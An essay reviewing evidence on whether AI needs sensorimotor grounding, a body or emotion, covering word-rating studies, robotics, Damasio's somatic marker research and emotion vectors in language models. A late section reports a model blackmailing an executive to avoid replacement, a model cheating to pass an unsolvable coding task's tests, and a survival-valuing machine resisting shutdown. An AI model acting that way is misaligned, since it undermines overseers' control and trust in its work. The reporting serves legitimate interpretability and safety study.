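For *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on scales that thousands of people had already used. Some scales measured qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a sense, such as smell, or through movements of a body part, such as the torso. The researchers then tested whether each model agreed with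 individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no sign of lower agreement.

| Type of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not about senses or movement (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's title fits three of the models better than it fits GPT-4, whose ratings on most of the sensory scales were much like a person's. GPT-4 was also trained on images, and it improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales closely linked to vision. The strength of that link accounted for about 70% of the variation in the improvement. For Gemini, which was also trained on images, it accounted for 26% of the variation in improvement over the text-only PaLM. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differed in many other ways, so training on images may not explain all of GPT-4's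 improvement. Movement was the weakest area, which Xu and colleagues suggest is because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because such knowledge depends more on having a body.

Newer models show a different kind of gap. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) gave 21 models abstract words such as "justice" and asked for whatever properties or situations came to mind. People tend to mention feelings and experiences, while models produce more word associations. The study sorted the answers into categories and compared the patterns across 293 words. No model's correlation with people was above 0.38, whereas two groups of people correlated at about 0.97. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and models that could process images did not close the gap.

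The same models did much better when the researchers asked them to rate words for qualities such as emotion or color. On these ratings, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human correlation, and larger models did better than small ones. So the models have most of the information but don't use it spontaneously as people do. The figure of 0.97 also makes them look somewhat worse than they are, because it compares averages over many people, and one person's associations would match the average less well.

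Adding vision to a language model doesn't automatically improve how it handles text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) compared language models before and after training that connected them to a vision system. The trained models did essentially no better on problems described in text, although they did much better when the same task was presented as an image. They didn't seem to benefit from picturing the problem, as a person might picture the triangle when reading a geometry question. The lack of improvement on text may be because the developers added vision only after the language model had been trained. *A failure of Imagination* also reports that further training on a model's own outputs can help.

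None of this evidence shows that models have much less general ability because they lack this experience. Agreement with sighted people is also a doubtful measure of intelligence. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind people judge similarities between birds differently from sighted people, and nobody would conclude from this that blind people are less intelligent. The lack of a body should matter most in physical work, where machines have always been weak.

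### Moravec's paradox

Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Like Brooks, he explained it by evolution. Natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without effort and don't notice how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and feels difficult because people are not very good at it.

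Another explanation is that people have recorded far more of their reasoning than of their movements. Libraries hold many proofs but hardly any records of how hard each finger presses when someone ties a shoe. Both explanations predict that chatbots will reason well while robots move clumsily. Their predictions differ for skills that evolved long ago but for which there is plenty of data. Recognizing objects is as ancient as walking, yet machines became good at it in the 2010s, once researchers had collected millions of labeled photographs. Speech recognition improved in much the same way. This favors the data explanation, although the evolutionary one may still explain why so much data was necessary.

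### What robots can do

Robots have improved fastest at moving around. The winner of Beijing's first half marathon for humanoid robots, in April 2025, took 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later a robot built by the phone maker Honor finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than any person has run the distance.

Handling objects is harder. Robots now do well at tasks they have practiced. The company Physical Intelligence reported in November 2025 that one of its robots had made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and the arm that Hu and colleagues tested completed most of its short tasks. They do less well at long chores. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a 2025 contest organized by Stanford researchers, programs controlled a simulated robot through 50 household activities. Entrants could train their programs on 10,000 demonstrations totaling about 1,200 hours. The winning program earned 26% of the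 available credit, even though the rules gave partial credit for unfinished chores.

At a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun argued that the gap remains wide. The Next Web reports that he pointed to the absence of domestic robots and of "Level 5" cars, which could drive anywhere a person can. He said no machine can do what a ten-year-old or even a house cat can. He is right about Level 5, since Waymo's cars drive themselves well but only in areas the company has chosen. The cat is a good example of agility, where robots are catching up, but it tells us little about domestic robots because cats can't do housework.

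LeCun thinks LLMs train on the wrong data and predict it in the wrong way, which is not really an argument for bodies. He told the same audience that his company's video models already detect when something impossible happens on screen, and that they learned to do this from video. If he is right, a system could learn most of what it needs about the physical world before it controlled a body.

### Hardware, data or intelligence

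A machine can fail at housework without lacking general intelligence. A person paralyzed from the neck down can't load a dishwasher, but could tell a helper exactly how to do it. To find out what robots lack, researchers need to assess a robot's mind separately from its body.

One way to test whether hardware or intelligence is holding a robot back is to have a person control it. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot. When a *Wall Street Journal* columnist tried it, a human operator was steering it by remote control, and it still took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. The operator's intelligence didn't make up for the robot's hands and controls. But hardware isn't the only obstacle. In 2024 Stanford researchers steered a two-armed robot that cost about $32,000 through cooking shrimp, wiping up spilled wine and other chores that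 no robot could reliably do by itself in an unfamiliar home. The BEHAVIOR result also suggests that the problem isn't only hardware, because a simulated robot has no motors to wear out.

A shortage of data explains much of the rest. The company Generalist AI said in November 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours of recordings of people and robots handling objects, then one of the largest such collections. Those recordings would take about 31 years to play continuously, while LeCun estimates that reading the internet's public text would take 400,000 years.

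The comparison with children is less favourable to supporters of scaling. Generalist's collection is about 17 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and most children spend only part of their waking time handling objects. Robots have less data than language models, but more than children. If they still need more, they learn less efficiently than children do, which is the objection critics also make about words and driving.

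How much this counts against general intelligence depends on the definition. Much paid work is physical, so robots' poor physical skills are a serious obstacle to meeting the economic definition in OpenAI's charter. They matter much less if AGI means matching people at cognitive tasks. A useful test for that definition would be to have a model talk a beginner through replacing a faucet in an unfamiliar house while watching through a phone camera. If the beginner succeeded as often as with a plumber guiding them over the phone, that would show that the model understands the job and lacks only the physical ability to do it.

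For robots themselves, the deciding evidence would be how their success rate in unfamiliar homes changes with hours of training data. Generalist reported that its models improved predictably with more data, but it was measuring its own product, mostly on tasks it chose. If success in unfamiliar homes keeps rising as companies collect millions of hours, the main shortage was data. If it levels off well below what a ten-year-old can do, even for robots with good hands, that will be the lasting failure LeCun's argument needs.

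## The argument that intelligence needs emotion

Even a robot that could load a dishwasher would not get hungry, frightened or bored. Antonio Damasio has argued since the early 1990s that people can't make sensible decisions by reasoning alone, because they depend on emotions that arise in the body. If he is right, and if machines need what people need, then more text and compute might never give a language model good judgment. The argument has these steps:

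1. Human judgment depends on emotion.
2. It depends specifically on emotion felt in the body, so a mere signal of how good or bad something is would not be enough.
3. A machine needs the same thing to match human judgment.
4. Scaling a language model can't supply it.
5. So scaling can't produce general intelligence.

People use "emotion" to mean both how a state such as fear changes behavior and how it feels. A child who is afraid of a dog stops, watches it and avoids that street next time. Engineers could build a machine that does all this, whether or not the machine experiences anything. So the argument requires evidence that the usefulness of emotions depends on a body or on experience, which is much harder to find than evidence that emotions are useful.

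### A man who could reason but not decide

Damasio built his case on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobes just above the eye sockets. The best known is a businessman he called Elliot, who lost much of this region because of a benign brain tumor. Time's *Glimpses of the Mind*, written about ten years after his operation, describes him as still intelligent, with a wry sense of humor. But he had trouble keeping appointments and had lost much of his savings on bad investments, and none of this seemed to bother him.

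Elliot's test results did not show the problem. *The somatic marker hypothesis*, a review by Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), reports that he scored normally or better on working memory, attention and flexible thinking, and knew how people are supposed to behave. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio recalls asking him how one might handle various social situations. Elliot gave many sensible options, then added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" At work he could spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance.

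Elliot also told Damasio that topics that had once moved him no longer did. Damasio concluded that the loss of emotion had caused the bad decisions. This is plausible, but the damaged region contains nearly a dozen areas, so the tumor could have harmed emotion and decision-making separately. Dunn and colleagues describe another patient with frontal damage, RMB, who did badly on Damasio's main test of decision-making even though his emotional reactions seemed largely normal.

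Emotion can also make decisions worse. Baba Shiv and colleagues (2005) gave people $20 and 20 chances to bet $1 on a coin toss that paid $2.50 for a win, so each bet earned 25 cents on average. Patients with damage to brain regions involved in emotion took about 84% of the bets, while healthy people took 58%, apparently because losing made them cautious. The case for the first step is therefore good but limited, because emotion seems to help people with the open-ended choices of ordinary life but makes some others worse.

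### Somatic markers and the Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio proposed the somatic (bodily) marker hypothesis to explain patients like Elliot. When a person considers an option that turned out badly before, the body reacts a little as it did then, perhaps with a tightening of the stomach, and the brain treats this reaction as a warning. Pleasant reactions mark promising options in the same way. These markers quickly rule out most options, so the person has to reason only about the few that remain, whereas Elliot, on this account, had to reason about all of them.

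Damasio's group tested the idea with a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. Players get $2,000 in play money and draw 100 cards from four decks, without being told the number in advance. Players win money on every card, but on some they also lose money.

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, totaling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
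| C | $50 | five, totaling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

In "Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy" (1997), Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues gave the game to ten healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage. They measured the electrical conductance of each player's skin, which rises when a person sweats slightly. They also stopped the game regularly to ask the players what they thought was going on.

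On average, the healthy players began to sweat before drawing from decks A and B, and started to prefer C and D, before they had a hunch about which decks were bad. The hunch came around the 50th card. By about the 80th, seven of the ten could explain the game clearly, and the other three never could but played well anyway. The patients didn't develop the warning response and kept choosing the bad decks. Three of the six worked out which decks were bad and still played badly.

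Those three patients are the strongest part of the result because, like Elliot, they had the relevant knowledge but didn't act on it.

### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said. Bechara's team had asked only broad questions, such as what the players could tell them about the game. Maia and McClelland repeated the experiment with 40 students. Half answered the same broad questions, and the other half completed a detailed questionnaire in which they rated each deck, estimated its wins and losses, and named the deck they would choose if they had to stick with one.

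Most of the students who answered the detailed questions could already identify a good deck when first asked, after 20 cards. They reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give estimates that justified the choice. Maia and McClelland claim to have shown that healthy people's play can be explained without unconscious markers, but they don't claim to have ruled such markers out.

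Another possible explanation is that the sweating reflects uncertainty, since decks A and B are riskier than C and D as well as worse. When another team changed the game so that the good decks had the most variable results, players sweated more before choosing the good decks, but still chose them. Damasio's group answered that the sweating in that version might have marked a positive feeling, but the brain would then need another signal to tell which kind of feeling it marked.

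Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their theory had never depended on what players knew. Its central claim is that emotional signals help people act on their knowledge, and it was still necessary to explain why some patients kept choosing decks they knew were bad.

Maia and McClelland traced the patients' poor play to the order of the cards. Deck B pays $100 nine times in a row before its first loss, so it looks like the best deck early on, and a good player has to learn to prefer it and then unlearn that preference. Patients with ventromedial damage have trouble with even very simple reversals of this kind. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by reordering the cards so that the bad decks no longer started well, and the patients then did about as well as healthy people. Maia and McClelland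 (2005) point out that if missing markers were the problem, the patients should have failed this version too, since reordering the cards didn't restore the markers.

That is the most damaging result for the hypothesis. Elliot's judgment was still poor, though, and trouble changing a habit when the rewards change could explain some of his difficulties outside the laboratory. In *Two Myths about Somatic Markers*, the philosophers Linquist and Bartol distinguish evidence that emotion matters to practical decisions from Damasio's account of how it does so. The experiments have weakened his account much more than the general idea that emotion matters.

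### Whether the signal has to come from the body

If people use signals from their bodies to judge the value of an option, those whose brains receive less information from the body should make worse decisions. North and O'Carroll tested this in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage* (2001). They studied people with complete paralysis from an injury at the sixth vertebra of the neck, which blocks most sensation from below the injury. Dunn and colleagues report that these patients did as well as healthy people at the gambling task.

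In *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004), Heims and colleagues tested six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control sweating, heart rate and other automatic responses. Strong emotion no longer produces the usual changes in these patients' bodies. They were still unimpaired at the gambling task, and Dunn and colleagues report that they did better than the comparison group. They also recognized facial expressions normally, and did worse only on a test of attributing emotions.

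The evidence on the other side is limited. Bechara's group found a mild impairment in 20 people with damaged peripheral nerves, but at the time of Dunn's review had published the result only in conference abstracts.

Damasio's defenders can point out that none of these patients was completely cut off from the body, since hormones and signals from the face still reached the brain. The disease also began in middle age, after decades of ordinary emotional experience. Damasio's theory allows for this through the "as-if" loop, in which the brain simulates a bodily reaction without waiting for the body to produce it. Dunn and colleagues complain, with some justification, that this makes the theory nearly impossible to refute, because no experiment could block both the simulation and every route from the body.

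The as-if loop also undermines the argument about machines. If a simulated reaction can guide a decision as well as a real one, then the decision depends on the information in the signal, which a computer could in principle also carry. A 2025 review of brain research, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, rejects the route through the body altogether. It quotes Damasio's description of a squirrel that "saw the cat, was jolted by the body state, and ran". Maia and McClelland note that the ventromedial region connects directly to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps select actions, so the brain has a shorter route.

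The somatic marker hypothesis also doesn't require people to feel anything when they make a decision. Damasio has always said that markers can work unconsciously. So even if every disputed experiment had supported him, the results would have shown that people need a bodily signal, but not that they need to feel it.

### Sutskever's value function

In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever told the story of a man whose brain damage had removed all emotion. The man was still articulate and did well on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever didn't name him, though he was probably thinking of Elliot. (If so, he overstated the loss. Damasio's Elliot still had brief flashes of anger.)

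He took the story as a clue to what AI agents lack. He guessed that people's emotions work somewhat like a value function, an agent's estimate of how well things are likely to go. More exactly, he suggested that the human value function is "modulated by emotions in some important way that's hardcoded by evolution".

Suppose a coding agent is ten minutes into a repair that isn't working. In past attempts, agents in a similar position succeeded 15 times out of 100 when they carried on and 60 times out of 100 when they started again with a different approach. The value of carrying on is therefore 0.15 and the value of starting again is 0.60, so the agent should start again. Without these estimates, it might carry on for another hour before learning that the approach had failed.

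People can use the same kind of estimate to decide when to stop deliberating. Damasio describes another patient with ventromedial damage who spent almost half an hour comparing two dates for his next appointment. If the dates were worth 10.0 and 10.2 to him and each further minute of thought subtracted 0.5, another minute would leave him with only 9.7, even if it were certain to identify the better date. He would do better to pick either date immediately. Most people would have felt impatient by then, and impatience serves roughly the same purpose as this calculation.

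Neither example requires a body. The estimates are predictions, and a network can learn them from records of what happened next. DeepMind did this for AlphaGo in 2016, training a network on 30 million board positions to predict who would win. Some early methods for training language models with reinforcement learning also used a value function. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model without one, instead sampling several answers to each problem and comparing their scores, which takes less memory.

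Patel raised the worry that a long chain of reasoning can go wrong and recover in so many ways that its value is hard to predict halfway through. Sutskever said this worry showed a "lack of faith in deep learning", and he expected value functions to become useful if they weren't already. He also said that anything a developer can do with a value function "you can do without, just more slowly". On his reading, then, emotion improves efficiency, and a developer could add an equivalent by refining existing training.

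Sutskever calls emotions relatively simple, and thinks this is why they still work in a world so different from the one they evolved in. He probably underrates them. Fear and anger both indicate that things are going badly, but fear pushes a person to retreat and anger to fight, so a single number can't replace them. Envy of a colleague's promotion requires a good understanding of careers and fairness, so it is a doubtful example of a simple signal that guides intelligence from outside. Emotions also help determine what a person wants. A value function only predicts reward, and something else has to define what counts as reward. Elliot could predict consequences well, but he may have had trouble because none of them mattered to him.

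These objections imply that the engineering would be harder, because a developer might need many signals, some learned along with everything else, and would have to choose the goals carefully. But the objections are about what emotions do, and they give no reason to think that only a living body could do the same things.

### Kadambi and colleagues on internal embodiment

Damasio and four colleagues have since applied his ideas to current AI in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025). They distinguish external embodiment, which is acting in the world, from internal embodiment, which is monitoring and regulating one's own internal state. A person's body, for example, keeps its temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits, and the signals involved affect attention, memory and mood. Robotics researchers are working on external embodiment,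 but Kadambi and colleagues say that nobody has given internal embodiment to a multimodal model, which is one that handles images as well as text.

Kadambi and colleagues' main illustration is a point-light display, about a dozen dots placed where a person's joints would be. People see a human figure at once. When the researchers showed such a picture to Gemini 2.0, its output compared the dots to a constellation. Later versions recognized the figure, but rotating it by 20 degrees made GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro fail. The researchers attribute people's ability to recognize the figure to their long experience of moving their own bodies.

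The example fits the theory poorly. Seeing a figure in dots is a visual task with no obvious connection to hunger or body temperature. The paper's glossary also notes that even newborns, who have never walked, can pick out the human form in these displays, which suggests that evolution built in some of the ability. Gemini improved from one version to the next without a body of either kind, and Kadambi and colleagues concede that more training and better architectures are likely to fix such failures. They are right that the models would still lack bodily experience, but the display would no longer be evidence that this lack does any harm.

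Their proposed tests are more useful, because a model could fail them for the right reason.

- In simulated homeostatic tasks, an agent has an energy level, a temperature and sources of stress that change over time. It has to rest or find food to keep them stable, even when that interferes with its assigned job.
- In prosocial tests, one agent's internal state affects another's, and researchers watch whether the agents share resources or help when another is in distress.
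- Tests of self-monitoring would check whether a model can report on its own internal state. Criticizing its last answer wouldn't count, because the answer is there on the page for it to read.

These tests all measure function. A program with a few variables and a sensible rule could pass the homeostatic test, much as a thermostat regulates a room, and nobody would say it has feelings. The researchers, whose paper appeared in *Neuron* on April 1, 2026, seem to accept this. McNulty (2026) reports in *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world* that they don't think future systems must copy human neurobiology. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body.'* adds that the internal signals could track things like uncertainty, confidence and processing load. A developer could therefore satisfy the proposal by adding such signals to a language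 model, without giving it anything like a bodily organ.

Kadambi told McNulty that today's systems have "no built-in costs or disincentives", and her co-author Marco Iacoboni thinks this leaves them with no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident mistakes. In "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues gave a more ordinary explanation, that most tests reward guessing. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would build in a disincentive with a one-line change to the scoring rule. The same guess would then earn 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so the model would score better by admitting ignorance.

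### Machines with something to lose

Kingson Man and Damasio had gone further in "Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines" (2019). They argued that a robot made of soft, easily damaged materials and filled with sensors would have something at stake, because its survival would depend on what it did. Events would then be good or bad for the robot itself, whereas an ordinary program only has a score that a programmer chose. They thought this might produce an equivalent of feeling and make machines more adaptable.

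The claim about adaptability can be tested without a robot. In "Need is All You Need" (2022), Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, and the digits a network classified changed how fast it learned. In effect, some digits were good for the network and others were bad. When the researchers kept changing which label went with which picture, these networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and the advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

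This is evidence that regulating an internal state can help a learner, and that the benefit doesn't require soft tissue, since the state was a number in a program. But the tasks were tiny by the standards of language models, and nobody has shown that the advantage holds at larger scale.

A machine that values its own survival might also be dangerous. Developers would rather have an agent that lets people switch it off, and a strong interest in staying on makes that harder. Man and Damasio hoped that vulnerability would lead to empathy. Kadambi and colleagues cite a study that gives this hope some support. In its simulations, vulnerable agents helped one another only when their internal states were coupled, so that one agent's need also affected the other.

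### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Language models may already have acquired some of the functions of emotion from text. Representing that a customer is angry helps a model predict what the customer will write next. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who felt that emotion, and recorded its internal activity as it processed them. They then averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions, which gave a vector, a pattern of activity characteristic of an emotion such as "afraid" or "calm".

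The vectors respond to what a text means. Researchers varied only the dose in a message from a user who said they had taken Tylenol. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

The researchers then tested whether the patterns affect behavior by steering the model, which means adding a vector to its activity while it works. They had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and rated the activities from its choices, the way chess players are rated from their games. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. If the model would otherwise choose an activity over some alternative half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time after the first shift and about 15% after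 the second.

Other experiments concerned misbehavior. In one set of scenarios, the model learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. According to *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering with "desperate" raised that rate to 72%, and steering with "calm" lowered it to zero. The same study found that steering works in models with as few as 124 million parameters, so the effect isn't limited to Claude. Steering can also be quite specific. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), it changed the emotion one model identified in a face 47% of the time, but changed the gender it identified only 2% of the time.

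The most interesting case for Sutskever's idea is a programming task that can't be solved without cheating. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that the "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the cheat had passed the tests. Steering the model towards desperation made cheating more common, which confirmed that the vector was a cause. A signal that rises as things go badly and then changes what the agent does at least resembles a value function. Sometimes the model's written reasoning stayed calm throughout and showed no sign of desperation.

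Anthropic says the vectors come largely from pretraining, though later training changes when they become active. This is direct evidence against the claim that scaling a language model can't produce anything that works like emotion. It doesn't show how well the vectors do the work of emotion. In this example they made the model behave worse, and they track the emotion relevant to the text at that moment, which may be a fictional character's. The researchers found no lasting mood in the model's activity, although the model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation. Kadambi and colleagues could fairly say that this is still not a persistent internal state.

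None of this evidence shows whether the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results don't imply experience. They add that the same method could extract vectors for hunger or physical soreness, and few people would conclude from such a vector that a model without muscles was sore. A model's own statements are weak evidence, because it learned to talk about feelings from people who have them. Some philosophers think that any system with the right functions would have experiences, while others, including Damasio, tie feeling to a living body. Steering experiments can't show which view is right, because both sides expect the same behavior.

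### What Elliot's case predicts about agents

If a system without feeling were like Elliot, it would do well on tests but manage its own affairs badly. It would deliberate far too long over trivial choices and repeat mistakes that it could easily explain.

AI agents have shown all of these symptoms. Xingyu Chen and colleagues reported in "Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?" (2024) that early reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as ordinary models on very easy sums. In 2025, Anthropic's Project Vend let Claude run a small shop in the company's office. Claude sold goods at a loss and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When an employee pointed out that this made no sense because nearly all its customers were employees with discounts, Claude agreed and said it would stop. Within days it was offering discounts again. This resembled the behavior of the patients who knew which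 decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

Later results fit the theory less well. Chen's team trained a model to prefer shorter solutions, and it used about half as many tokens on a standard mathematics test without losing accuracy. Anthropic gave its shopkeeper a newer model, better tools and a rule that it must check costs before quoting a price, and by December 2025 the shop had mostly stopped losing money. Neither kind of fix was available to Elliot's doctors, and neither involved a body or, as far as anyone can tell, a feeling.

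Later agents resemble him even less. Choosing which experiment to run next is an open-ended decision under uncertainty, and under the theory this kind of judgment should fail first without emotion. Yet on the TasteVal tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 made those choices more efficiently than the human experts. Agents still fail at many ordinary jobs, but those failures aren't evidence of missing emotion in particular, because poor generalization, missing context and too little practice at long tasks could also cause them.

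Elliot is also an odd comparison for a machine, because he had relied on his emotions for more than thirty years before he lost them, and the rest of his brain had developed around them. The effects of that loss can't show what a mind that developed without emotions would need.

Interpretability researchers could run a closer equivalent of his operation. Steering adds an emotion vector to a model, but they could also remove the emotion vectors from an agent and then give it both short reasoning tests and long tasks such as running a shop. Suppose the agent still did well on the tests but failed at the long tasks, and removing the same number of unrelated vectors didn't cause those failures. That would be good evidence that language models depend on emotion-like signals much as people do. It would also mean that they had learned those signals from text.
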